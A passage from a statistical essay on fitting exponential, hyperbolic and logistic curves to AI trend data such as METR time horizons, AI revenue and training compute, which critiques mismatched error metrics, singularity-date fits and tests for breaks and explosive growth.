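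Fitting a curve to the raw values by least squares would be right if every observation had an error of the same absolute size, say plus or minus $1 billion. This is rarely plausible for compute estimates and revenue reports. For example, a revenue estimate for a company that earned $50 million would not be off by $1 billion. Proportional errors are a much better default for these series, so the curve should be fitted to the logs of the values.

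A public exchange in 2025 about METR's time horizons turned on this choice. After METR added GPT-5 to its data, one analyst fitted an exponential and a set of hyperbolas of the form

H = A / (t* − t)^q

where H is the time horizon and t* is the singularity date. The hyperbolas appeared to win easily. A critic then read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbolas to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logs, but scored all the curves by squared error on the raw horizons. Either way of fitting is legitimate. The mistake was to optimise the exponential for one measure and judge it by another.

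| Curve | Fitted to | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | logs | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | raw values | 0.21 |
| Exponential | raw values | 0.11 |
| Hyperbola | logs | 6.9 |

The top two rows show the original comparison. When the critic fitted both curves to raw values, the exponential had about half the hyperbola's error. The hyperbola's author agreed and corrected the post.

The table is weaker evidence for the critic's conclusion that the exponential also fits better in logs. The 6.9 seems to be an error on raw values too, since the critic compares it directly with the other figures. A hyperbola fitted to logs can fit the raw values very badly if it shoots up slightly too early. A fair comparison in logs would need the log errors of both log fits.

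The original results contained another warning, unrelated to the code. A hyperbola with power q has growth exponent p = 1 + 1/q, so q = 1 means p = 2, and a very large q is practically an exponential. The error kept falling as q rose, all the way to q = 40, where p is 1.025, so the hyperbola fit better as it approached an exponential. The author limited q to 3 or less, partly by analogy with physics, where such powers are usually close to 1, and this limit largely determined the date of the singularity. The fitted date was November 2025 for q = 1 and May 2026 for q = 2, both of which have passed, November 2026 for q = 3, and December 2027 for q = 5.

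None of this shows that time horizons grow exponentially. The critic also tried a double exponential, which was almost indistinguishable from the exponential by eye, and an S-shaped curve, which had an even lower error but more parameters. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar result from the underlying task data. Four growth shapes fitted equally well, but the 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years was mid-2031 to late 2033 with a linear trend and mid-2028 to early 2032 with a quadratic one.

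### Fitting a hyperbola and profiling its date

Fitting a hyperbola directly requires estimating the scale A, the power q and the singularity date t* together. No formula gives the least-squares estimates, so the software starts from a guess and improves it step by step. It can stop at a poor solution or fail altogether, for instance if it tries a t* earlier than the last observation, because the hyperbola's formula breaks down after t*. The three parameters also compensate for one another, so a later t* with a larger q can produce nearly the same curve over the observed years.

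The compensation is easier to see, and the fit much more reliable, if the analyst fixes the date first. Taking logs gives

ln Y = ln A − q ln(t* − t)

which is a straight line in ln(t* − t) once t* is known. The analyst picks a date, fits the line by ordinary least squares, writes down the error, and repeats this for a whole range of dates. A plot of error against date is called a profile. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suspects that von Foerster and his colleagues did a rough version of this in 1960, settling on the date somewhat informally and then fitting the rest.

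Here is the profile for the five yearly values of the p = 1.2 hyperbola used above. The hyperbola's true singularity is 3.6 years away. A singularity date is in the 95% interval if its sum of squared log errors is less than 3.84σ² above the minimum, where σ is the typical proportional error of one observation.

| Assumed singularity, years from today | Best-fitting p | Sum of squared log errors | Inside the interval with 10% errors? | With 20% errors? |
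|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.132 | no | yes |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.023 | yes | yes |
| 3.6 | 1.20 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 1.14 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.032 | yes | yes |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.060 | no | yes |
| never (exponential) | 1 | 0.104 | no | yes |

With errors of 10%, the interval runs from about 1.7 to 12 years. It is lopsided because moving a distant date further away hardly changes the curve over the observed years. With errors of 20%, the interval has no upper limit and includes the exponential. Reporting only the best estimate, 3.6 years, would hide this uncertainty.

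The profile also shows when a series has no singularity. The error then keeps falling, or flattens out, as the candidate date moves later, and the "best" date is just the latest one the analyst tried. If a fitted date sits at the edge of the search range, widening the range will move it.

### Regressing the growth rate on the level

The growth equation offers a more direct route to p. Since g = rY^(p − 1), taking logs gives

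ln g = ln r + (p − 1) ln Y

A plot of log growth rate against log level should therefore be a straight line with slope p − 1. The analyst does not need to guess the singularity date, because it does not appear in this relationship, and the method favors neither sub-exponential nor super-exponential growth.

Suppose three successive yearly figures are $29.4 billion, $100 billion and $507 billion. The growth rates, measured as differences in logs, are 1.22 and 1.62. The matching levels are the geometric midpoints of each interval, about $54 billion and $225 billion. The slope is ln(1.62/1.22) divided by ln(225/54), or 0.20. Adding 1 gives the correct p, 1.2.

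The method magnifies errors in the data because it calculates growth rates from differences. If the middle figure is 10% too high, the first growth rate is too high and the second too low, and the estimate of p falls from 1.2 to 1.1. If the figure is 10% too low, the estimate rises to 1.31. Longer intervals reduce the problem because the true growth is larger relative to the errors, but they leave fewer data points.

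Using the level at the start of each interval instead of the midpoint also introduces a bias. An overestimate at the start raises the level and lowers the growth that follows, which tilts the line downwards and makes growth look more sub-exponential than it is. Using the level at the end has the reverse bias, and at the midpoint the two roughly cancel. Periods in which the quantity shrank are also a problem, because a negative growth rate has no log. Dropping them would inflate the growth rates, so it is better to fit g = rY^(p − 1) directly by nonlinear least squares.

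The economist Michael Kremer applied that approach in 1993 to estimates of world population going back a million years. Roodman quotes one of Kremer's results, which corresponds to a p of 2.03, close to von Foerster's. Roodman's own method gives a p of only about 1.5 for population, though the two series do not cover exactly the same years.

### Random shocks inside the growth process

A plague can slow population growth for a long time, because fewer people survive to have children and invent things. A model that only adds noise around a fixed curve misses this effect, since it assumes that the next population figure will return to the curve. Kremer's method accounts for the effect from one observation to the next by predicting the growth over each interval from the population at its start. Roodman objects that it ignores how shocks affect growth within an interval. It adds a single random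 error to the growth over the whole interval, although a plague in the early years would also slow growth in the later ones. Two five-year steps of such a model are therefore not equivalent to one ten-year step, and the model may underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes.

Roodman therefore put the shocks into the growth equation itself, so that they act at every moment. In the notation used here, his model is

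dY = (rY^p + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^p) dW

The rY^p term is the familiar one, and the δY term allows for steady depreciation or appreciation. The last term adds random shocks, dW, scaled by σ. Because shocks accumulate continuously, the same model covers intervals of any length, which matters for a series whose first two points are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart. Roodman chose the form of the shock term so that the probability of each observation, given the one before, has an exact formula. But this form also makes the size of the shocks depend on p, the same parameter that governs growth, and real shocks may not follow that rule.

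Roodman then used maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. On simulated histories, the maximum likelihood estimates of p had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for nonlinear least squares. Roodman acknowledges that his method was bound to do well because the histories came from his own model, but the size of the gap is still informative.

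Fitting the model to gross world product (the world economy's total output) since 10,000 BCE gives a p of about 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The model produces a distribution of possible futures rather than a single one. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) shows twenty simulated histories, all starting from the same point in 10,000 BCE. In one, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, and in others this has still not happened by 5000 CE. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years.

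In Roodman's fitted model, the probability of never reaching a singularity, starting from 2019, is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, even though he had hoped that randomness would make the singularity only a possibility. Nobody should be that confident about the world economy. Such intervals account for random shocks and imprecise parameters, but they assume that the equation itself is right. The choice of data matters too. Adding estimates back to a million years BCE moves the median singularity date to 2041, and also using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 moves it to 2060.

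Roodman's check of the model may be the most useful part for analysts of AI. For each observation, he refitted the model to the earlier data and found the observation's percentile in the forecast distribution. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, in no particular order. But 1820, 1870 and 1913 all fell above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 were all low. Output grew faster than forecast during industrialisation and has recently grown more slowly than forecast, so the growth process has probably changed in ways that a single equation doesn't capture.

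### Why R-squared says little about shape

R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in a series that a fitted curve accounts for. In a series that has grown a hundredfold, nearly all the variation comes from the growth, so any curve that rises at about the right speed will have an R² close to 1.

The straight line fitted earlier to five exact values of a hyperbola is the wrong curve, even though its R² is 0.988. Extended for three years, it gives $1.3 trillion, while the hyperbola gives $740 trillion.

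Epoch AI reports an R² of 0.98 for a single exponential fitted to Anthropic's run-rate revenue, but the same analysis moderately favours a break in July 2025, with growth of about 7x a year afterwards instead of 10x. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* fits a hyperbola to world GDP from the year 1 to 1973 with an R² of 0.9986. The hyperbola's best-fitting singularity date was 23 July 2005.

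### Scores that penalise flexibility

A kinked exponential can never fit worse than a straight line, because it becomes one when its two growth rates are equal. Comparing squared errors alone would therefore always favour the more flexible curve. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a charge for each parameter. For a least squares fit it is, up to a constant,

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

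where n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of parameters. Lower is better. With 20 observations, each extra parameter costs ln 20, or about 3 points. A kink adds two parameters, a second growth rate and a break date, so it has to cut the squared error by at least 26% to pay for itself. Even this may be too lenient, since a searched break date gives the curve more freedom than an ordinary parameter does.

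A difference in BIC converts roughly to odds of e^(difference/2). Epoch AI favored a break in Anthropic's revenue by 7 to 1, a difference of about 3.9 points. That difference is worth reporting but too small to rely on if the data are in much doubt.

BIC scores are comparable only if both curves describe the same numbers. To compare a model with errors in ln Y against one with errors in Y, the analyst must add twice the sum of ln Y to the log model's BIC. This correction accounts for the change of scale and would have allowed a proper comparison even between the mismatched fits to METR's data.

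A likelihood ratio test applies only when one model is a special case of the other, as the exponential is of the growth equation (with p = 1). The likelihood is the probability that a fitted model assigns to the observed data. If the simpler model is true and the other has one extra parameter, twice the difference in log likelihood should rarely exceed 3.84. Roodman used such a test to reject exponential growth of gross world product. The usual thresholds do not hold when the date of a break is chosen by searching the data, because an exponential without a break has no break date, and the search inflates the test statistic. The test also does not apply to a hyperbola and a kinked exponential, since neither is a special case of the other, but BIC can still rank them.

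### Testing on unseen data

Instead of applying the penalty, cross-validation tests each curve on data left out of the fit. In the ten-fold version, the analyst splits the observations at random into ten groups, fits each curve to nine of them, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until every group has been left out once. A curve that has only fitted the noise in the nine groups will predict the tenth poorly.

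Cross-validation and BIC can disagree. In Epoch AI's compute data for Google DeepMind's largest models, BIC favoured a break but cross-validation did not, and Epoch kept the simple exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves, including a hyperbola, by how well they predicted unseen data. Two separate straight lines did best on three of four measures of capability. One of those measures was the log of METR's time horizon, where two separate lines amount to a discontinuous exponential in the time horizon itself.

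Testing on random groups of points mostly shows whether a curve can fill gaps between known points, but a forecaster needs to know how well it predicts beyond the last one. It is therefore better to fit each curve to the data up to some date, score it on the following year or two, move the date forward and repeat. Hyperbolas can do worst in this test, because one that is too steep will soon miss by a huge factor.

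The bootstrap measures how much the results depend on which observations are in the sample. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with some points appearing more than once and others not at all, and refits every curve, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the estimates gives an interval for each parameter, and the share of samples in which each curve fits best shows how secure the ranking is. The simple version assumes that the observations are independent, which is false for most of these series. The analyst also needs to count the fits that fail. Epoch discarded fewer than 5 failed hyperbolic fits per 1,000 samples, which is too few to matter, but if a third had failed, the remaining samples would mostly be those that happened to bend upwards.

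### Auditing a singularity date

Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) is partly a joke, complete with a countdown to the millisecond, but it is open enough about its method to make a good exercise. Pedersen collected five series: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) that a dollar buys, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot assistant, and the yearly count of research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI. To each he fitted

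y = k / (t* − t) + c

with a separate k and c for every series and one date, t*, for all of them.

The combined error was lowest at the edge of the search range, which, as described above, is a sign that the fit has not found a singularity. Pedersen noticed this and profiled each series separately, looking for a date at which R² peaks. Only the count of papers had such a peak, in July 2034.

In the sensitivity check, leaving out any of the other four series does not move the date, but leaving out the papers series moves it back to the edge of the range. Copilot's series has only two points, so a curve with two free constants passes through both whatever date is chosen. When a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

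He acknowledges all of that. The formula has a more serious problem. As t* moves far into the future, k/(t* − t) + c approaches a straight line, so the search for a peak compares a hyperbola with linear growth, not with exponential growth. But an exponential also curves upwards, so it will produce a peak too. For a series growing at a continuous rate g, matching the curvature puts the peak about 2/g years after the middle of the data. A count of papers that grew by a steady 25% a year would therefore give a predicted singularity roughly nine years after that midpoint. The peak shows that the count has grown faster than linearly, which is true of nearly anything that grows by a percentage each year.

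The same oversight undermines the conclusion that machines are improving linearly while only human excitement is accelerating. Pedersen took logs of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line means exponential growth. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they cannot go to infinity.

The 95% interval around the date is correctly computed from a profile, but it assumes that the hyperbola is the right curve and that the errors are independent. The errors are correlated because yearly counts taken less than a year apart share papers. The interval also does not account for Pedersen's choice of the one series, out of five, that had a peak. A better analysis could count new papers in periods that don't overlap, divide by the total number of AI papers to remove the growth of the field, and fit the growth equation in logs, with p = 1 as a possible result.

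## What a short, changing series can show

A confidence interval for a growth rate or a singularity date depends on how errors in different years are related. The intervals calculated so far assumed that each year's error is independent of the others. In revenue and spending data, errors often carry over from one year to the next. When a developer loses a large customer, for example, every later revenue figure is lower too. Most of these series also cover only a few years, and the process behind them may have changed within that time.

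### Fixed trends and random walks

Two quite different processes can produce the same jagged upward line on a log plot. One is a fixed trend with noise around it:

ln Y(t) = a + gt + e(t)

Here e(t) is a random error. A bad quarter puts one point below the line, and the next quarter returns to it. The other process is a random walk with drift:

ln Y(t) = ln Y(t − 1) + g + e(t)

In each period the log of the quantity grows by g, the drift, plus a random shock. The series has no tendency to return to its earlier path, so a shock that lowers revenue by 20% also lowers all later revenue by 20%.

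A series that fluctuates around a fixed trend line and a random walk with upward drift are both non-stationary, because their average level rises. Subtracting the trend line from the first leaves noise with a constant mean and variance, but subtracting it from the random walk leaves the sum of all past shocks, whose variance keeps growing.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied the historical costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. A random walk with drift gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fixed trend, especially over short horizons. But many of the series had only 15 or 20 yearly points, and most were too short for a formal test to tell the two processes apart.

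AI series cover even fewer years, so the analyst has to choose between a fixed trend and a random walk from knowledge of the series. An error in the estimated compute of one model does not carry over to the next, which suits a fixed trend. Shocks to revenue and installed capacity are probably closer to a random walk, because customers and data centres remain from one year to the next. Many series contain both kinds of error, so a cautious analyst calculates the interval both ways and reports the wider one.

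### Why monthly data do not help

For a random walk, the natural estimate of the growth rate is the total change in logs divided by the number of years, T. Only the first and last values matter, because everything in between cancels out. If s is the typical size of one year's shock, the standard error of the growth rate is

s / √T

Three years of data with s = 0.2 give a standard error of about 0.12, whether the figures are yearly, monthly or daily, because monthly figures only split each year's shock into twelve with the same total variance. More frequent figures do help estimate s, and they can average out measurement errors at the start and end of the series.

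An ordinary least squares fit to the logs does not show this limit because it assumes independent errors. For a random walk with n observations, its standard error is too small by a factor of about √(1.5n), which is about 7 for three years of monthly data. If the true growth rate is fourfold a year and s = 0.2, the software would typically report a 95% interval of about 3.9x to 4.1x. An interval that accounts for the random walk would be about 3.2x to 5.0x.

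Forecasts spread out faster still. Farmer and Lafond derived the expected squared error, in logs, of a random-walk forecast:

s² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

In the formula, m is the number of yearly changes in the data, τ is the number of years ahead, and s is now the estimated size of a year's shock. The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the analyst knows the growth rate exactly. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which repeats every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. The fraction in front adjusts for estimating s from the same few points. With five yearly changes and s = 0.2, a typical error is a factor of about 1.4 after one year and 2.4 after five. With three changes, the formula has no finite value.

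Even that may be optimistic for AI. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks, and a straight line fits the relationship well. Extending the line to fourfold yearly growth would put s at about 1.1, five times the value used here. This estimate is rough because the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved by only about 2.3x a year, and the data are unit costs, not spending or revenue.

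Farmer and Lafond found that trends in technology costs were fairly consistent. Some series had clear structural breaks, but these were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. Their choice of sample makes this result look slightly too favorable, because they dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that had shown no significant improvement over the full period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop.

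### Spurious regression

Unrelated random walks can also appear to be related. *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (Granger and Newbold, 1974) simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. A standard test at the 5% level should find a relationship in about 5% of such pairs, but it found one in about three-quarters. The test statistic averaged 4.5 instead of the expected 0.8, which suggests that the standard error was understated by a factor of 5.6. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables instead of one, the test found a relationship 96% of the time.

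*Illustrating Spurious Regressions* (Giles, 2015) points out that more data make the problem of spurious regression worse. The reported standard error keeps shrinking while the true uncertainty does not.

Regressing changes instead of levels removes most of the false findings. When Granger and Newbold regressed the changes in one random walk on the changes in another, only 8% of pairs tested as related. The textbook chapter *Regression with Stationary Time Series* gives an example with real data, in which regressing American League baseball attendance on US GDP per person gives an R² of 0.94, but regressing the yearly changes gives 0.005. An analyst who regresses AI revenue on training compute should expect a similarly high R² in levels, whether or not the two are linked.

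The Durbin–Watson statistic, which measures how closely each residual resembles the one before, is a useful warning sign. It is near 2 when errors are independent and near 0 when the residuals drift slowly from one side of the line to the other. Granger and Newbold advised fitting the model to both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. For a growth curve, that means fitting both the log values and the growth rates.

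### The power to detect curvature

Measuring a change in the growth rate is much harder than measuring the rate itself. Suppose the errors are independent, which is the favourable case, and the analyst fits ln Y = a + bt + ct² to n evenly spaced points over T years. The part of t² that a straight line cannot absorb has a variance of T⁴/180. The standard error of c is therefore s√180/(T²√n), where s is the typical error of one log value. The growth rate changes by 2cT across the window, and the standard error of that change is

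26.8s / (T√n)

For three years of quarterly data with 20% errors (T = 3, n = 12, s = 0.2), the standard error of the change in the log growth rate is 0.52. An acceleration from 3x to 5x a year changes that rate by ln 5 − ln 3, or 0.51, which is about one standard error. A standard test would detect a real and steady acceleration of this size about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detection, the acceleration would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, such as a rise from 2x to 8.5x a year within three years.

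If the errors are permanent shocks, the corresponding formula is about 3.5s/√T, which again does not depend on the number of points. The table uses s = 0.2 in both columns, but s is the error of one value in the first column and the size of a year's shock in the second.

| Data | Standard error of the change in growth rate, independent errors | Same, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years, quarterly | 0.52 | 0.40 |
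| 3 years, monthly | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 years, weekly | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 6 years, quarterly | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 10 years, quarterly | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Weekly data solve the problem of a short series only if each week's error is independent of the last, which is hardly plausible for figures leaked from the same company.

Converting these standard errors with p ≈ 1 + 2c/g² gives the growth exponent p a standard error of about 0.09 for the quarterly series when growth is around fourfold a year. An estimate of p = 1 would then have a 95% interval from about 0.82 to 1.18. That is nearly the range in the $100 billion example, where moving from p = 0.8 to p = 1.2 changed the three-year forecast by a factor of about 360.

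### Five curves through the same points

It is easier to detect that growth has accelerated than to identify the shape of the acceleration. If a series grows 3x a year for 18 months and then 5x a year for another 18, five different curves come close to its twelve quarterly points, even when those points are recorded without error.

| Curve | Typical gap from the points | Growth over the next two years |
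|---|---|---|
| Growth of 3x a year plus one S-shaped boost | 2% | 10x |
| Single exponential | 11% | 15x |
| Kinked exponential (the true curve) | 0% | 25x |
| Exponential with a squared-time term | 3% | 75x |
| Hyperbola | 3% | about 650x |

With errors of 20%, gaps of 2% or 3% are too small to detect. A test of the squared term would fail to reject even the single exponential in more than half of such series. The hyperbola reaches its singularity about three years after the last data point. By then the S-shaped boost, which raises the level about 2.5-fold in total, is nearly over.

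The boost stands for a new technology that improves quickly and then runs out of room. A stack of boosts looks like steady exponential growth if they arrive at regular intervals, and like acceleration if they arrive more and more often. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, uses the airspeed record as an example. Propeller planes improved until they neared their limits, and then jets took over. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had a strong enough reason to build a successor. An analyst could not have known from the record speeds alone whether another type of engine was coming.

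People have also disagreed about breaks in much longer series. Will Steffen and his colleagues saw a sharp upturn in many measures of human activity around 1950, and other researchers later named this upturn the Great Acceleration. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (Nielsen, 2018) argues that no abrupt acceleration happened then and that smooth curves describe the same data. The paper is a single-author preprint and its position is a minority one, but it shows that even with a long series, looking at the data is not enough to settle whether there was a break.

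### Searching for a break date

If a company changed its prices in March, an analyst can test for a break at that date by comparing growth before and after it, and a test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. That threshold is far too low if the analyst instead searches for the date that gives the highest statistic. In three years of monthly growth rates with no break, a search over the middle 70% of the dates would find a "significant" break roughly a third of the time.

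In 1998, the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published methods for testing for one or several breaks at unknown dates. The methods use higher thresholds to account for the search over possible dates. For a single break in the average growth rate within the middle 70% of the series, the 5% threshold is about 8.6. The methods also give a confidence interval for the break date, which is often wide. The thresholds are large-sample approximations, so they are only a rough guide for 36 monthly figures.

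It is safer to apply a break test to growth rates than to log levels. A random walk with several positive shocks in a row will look like a kinked exponential on a log plot, even though its drift has not changed.

Perron showed in 1989 that standard tests also tend to accept a random walk when the true process is a fixed trend with one break. When he allowed for a break at the 1929 crash or the 1973 oil shock, most of the US economic series he examined looked like trends with a break. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected in 1992 that he had chosen the break dates after looking at the data. When their test accounted for that choice, the evidence against random walks was weaker.

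### Ceilings estimated from early data

A logistic curve lies below the exponential it initially follows by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. A quantity at 10% of its ceiling is therefore 10% below the exponential. If the quantity grows fourfold a year, the gap was less than 3% a year earlier. If the data have errors of 20%, an analyst cannot tell whether the ceiling is ten times today's level or a thousand times.

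This problem is central to a dispute about METR's time horizons. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found exponential growth since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where absolute growth peaks, was 6 June 2025. The paper concluded that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth.

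Only three of the 15 models came out after that date, so the evidence for a slowdown was thin. The comparison of errors was also unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the logistic curve to raw horizons and METR's exponential to the logs of the horizons, then scored both on raw horizons, where the logistic curve's squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's. The same mismatch had already misled the analyst who fitted hyperbolas to these data in 2025.

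Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training to reason step by step. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. Replacing the S-curves with exponentials made the error 14 times as large, which they took as support for the S-curves. But the exponential version also had more than eight times the error of METR's plain exponential, which is a special case of it. A more flexible curve can only do worse than its own special case if the two were fitted to different targets, so the errors are weak evidence about the curve's shape.

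Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about products of many S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. While all the curves are still rising, the product's growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. It drops by the same amount each time a curve flattens, until it reaches zero. On a log plot, their approximation bends steadily downwards between the first and last inflection points, although they describe it as exponential growth followed by a plateau. In this model, exponential growth would continue only if new S-curves kept joining the product.

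In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR responds to such fits that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that small changes in early data can move a fitted ceiling enormously. The second argument is stronger. A logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits an exponential series almost perfectly, so the absence of slowing makes a ceiling impossible to estimate but does not rule one out. METR also reports that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

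Later measurements went well above the single logistic curve. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes two months after that point, so the ceiling was probably no higher than about four and a half hours. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR had enlarged its set of tasks and considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, but even the bottom of the interval is nearly twice the ceiling. A later conference version of the paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still states in its abstract that the inflection point has passed.

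The failed ceiling does not prove that growth is exponential, since a logistic curve with a higher ceiling would fit the longer series. It also does not refute the two-part model in the same way, because that model put the inflection in reasoning three months after the Mythos test. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make their own forecast, but their curve proved fragile too.

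Astral Codex Ten lists cases in which forecasters predicted a plateau too soon, including solar power and falling birth rates. The post suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, this rule gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The rule keeps an analyst from assuming that the turning point is now, but the result depends on an arbitrary starting date.

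METR's data are just as uninformative about a singularity. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also fits a curve with a finite singularity date. The fit is Bayesian, so it starts from a range of plausible dates and narrows it where the data allow, but the range barely changed. The saturating curve, one of the four shapes that fitted equally well, almost never reached a horizon of one working month, whereas the exponential reached it in September 2028 on average.

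METR's data cannot settle the matter, partly because the points on its chart are not independent. Each is estimated from the same 228 tasks, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes. If the long tasks are easier for AI than their human completion times suggest, the estimated horizons of all the strongest models will be too high, and the chart will bend upwards for a reason unrelated to progress.

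### Two futures for carbon dioxide

Atmospheric carbon dioxide provides a longer record for testing whether data can distinguish an exponential from a hyperbola. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (Hüsler and Sornette, 2011) fitted both curves to measurements from ice cores and, for later years, air samples. Each curve described the carbon dioxide above a constant baseline, which the fit also estimated.

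| Period | Growth rate of the exponential | Hyperbola's growth exponent p | Hyperbola's singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1954, ice cores | 0.66% a year | 1.65 | 2304 |
| 1959–2009, air samples | 1.6% a year | 1.73 | 2132 |
| 1850–2009, both | 2.4% a year | 1.33 | 2129 |

Within each of the two shorter periods, the exponential and hyperbolic curves were almost indistinguishable and had practically the same squared error. But exponential growth could continue at the same rate indefinitely, while the hyperbolic trend had to break down before 2132 or 2304, depending on the period. Hüsler and Sornette read a singularity date as a sign that the system will change its behaviour around that time, not as a forecast of infinite carbon dioxide.

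They still favoured the hyperbola, partly because it fitted the whole period better and partly because the exponential's growth rate more than doubled between the two shorter periods. Neither reason is very strong. The hyperbola has one more parameter, yet it reduced the squared error over the whole period by only 12%, and the data came from two kinds of measurement. The growth rates are also hard to compare because the baseline was fitted separately for each period. The rate for the whole period is higher than the rate for either part, which suggests that the baselines differed a lot.

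Their other argument came from a theoretical model in which a larger population improves technology faster and better technology makes the population grow faster. Neither would grow faster than exponentially if the other stood still, but together they follow a hyperbola. Such a mechanism can justify a curve that the data alone cannot identify, if someone measures the feedback separately.

Fits to world population also depend heavily on the period chosen. Hüsler and Sornette's hyperbola for 1850 to 1965 had a p of about 3 and a singularity in 1988, whereas von Foerster's had a p of 2 and a singularity in 2026. For 1970 to 2008, Hüsler and Sornette's hyperbola had a singularity in 3939 and was indistinguishable from an exponential, so they chose the exponential because it was simpler.

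### Tests for explosive growth

Financial economists have a test designed for runaway growth in stock prices, and it can be adapted to AI series. It estimates the coefficient ρ in

y(t) = a + ρy(t − 1) + e(t)

When ρ is below 1, shocks fade and the series returns to its average. When ρ is 1, the series is a random walk, which econometricians say has a unit root. When ρ is above 1, the series is explosive, meaning that the effect of each shock grows over time. The usual unit-root tests compare a unit root with the alternative that ρ is below 1, while a right-tailed test uses the alternative that ρ is above 1.

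In 2011 Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu applied a right-tailed test for explosive growth to the Nasdaq stock index. They ran the test on the early part of the data, repeated it after adding each new observation, and kept the largest statistic. Because they searched for the maximum, they used a higher threshold than a single test would need. The procedure dated the start of the explosive phase to 1995, before the market peaked in 2000.

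For AI compute or revenue, the interpretation of ρ depends on whether y is the quantity or its log. A quantity that quadruples every year has a ρ of 4, so ordinary exponential growth counts as explosive in the test. In logs, exponential growth with permanent shocks is a random walk with drift, and ρ is exactly 1. A ρ above 1 then means that the growth rate rises with the log of the quantity, which is double-exponential growth. A hyperbola or an upward break can also push the estimate above 1, so a positive result is evidence of acceleration but not of a singularity.

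The test is weak in short series. If growth accelerates from 3x to 5x a year over three years, the monthly ρ is only about 1.011. With yearly shocks of 0.2, its standard error is about 0.008, so the estimate would typically be 1.3 standard errors above 1, below the 1.64 needed for even a simple one-sided test. A repeated search has a higher threshold, which makes detection even less likely. Phillips, Wu and Yu had more than thirty years of monthly prices, while an AI revenue series may have a dozen irregular reports. Failing to find an explosive root in such a series is therefore almost no evidence that growth is exponential.

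## Training compute since 1950

Estimates of training compute go back to the early 1950s, much further than data on AI revenue or time horizons. The compute used to train leading models has since grown by a factor of more than 10^20, so an error in one estimate affects a fitted curve much less than it would with three years of revenue reports. Even so, analysts writing between 2018 and 2022 reported doubling times from 3.4 months to more than two years for parts of the same decade. Their analyses differed mainly in which models they counted and which years they covered.

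### Estimates from 2018 to 2024

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5x a year. It covered 15 systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that popularised deep learning, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves. OpenAI chose well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate it. Where possible, it counted the operations in the training run. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within about 7%. OpenAI then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the compute estimates. It later added results from 1959 to 2012, a period in which compute had doubled about every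 two years.

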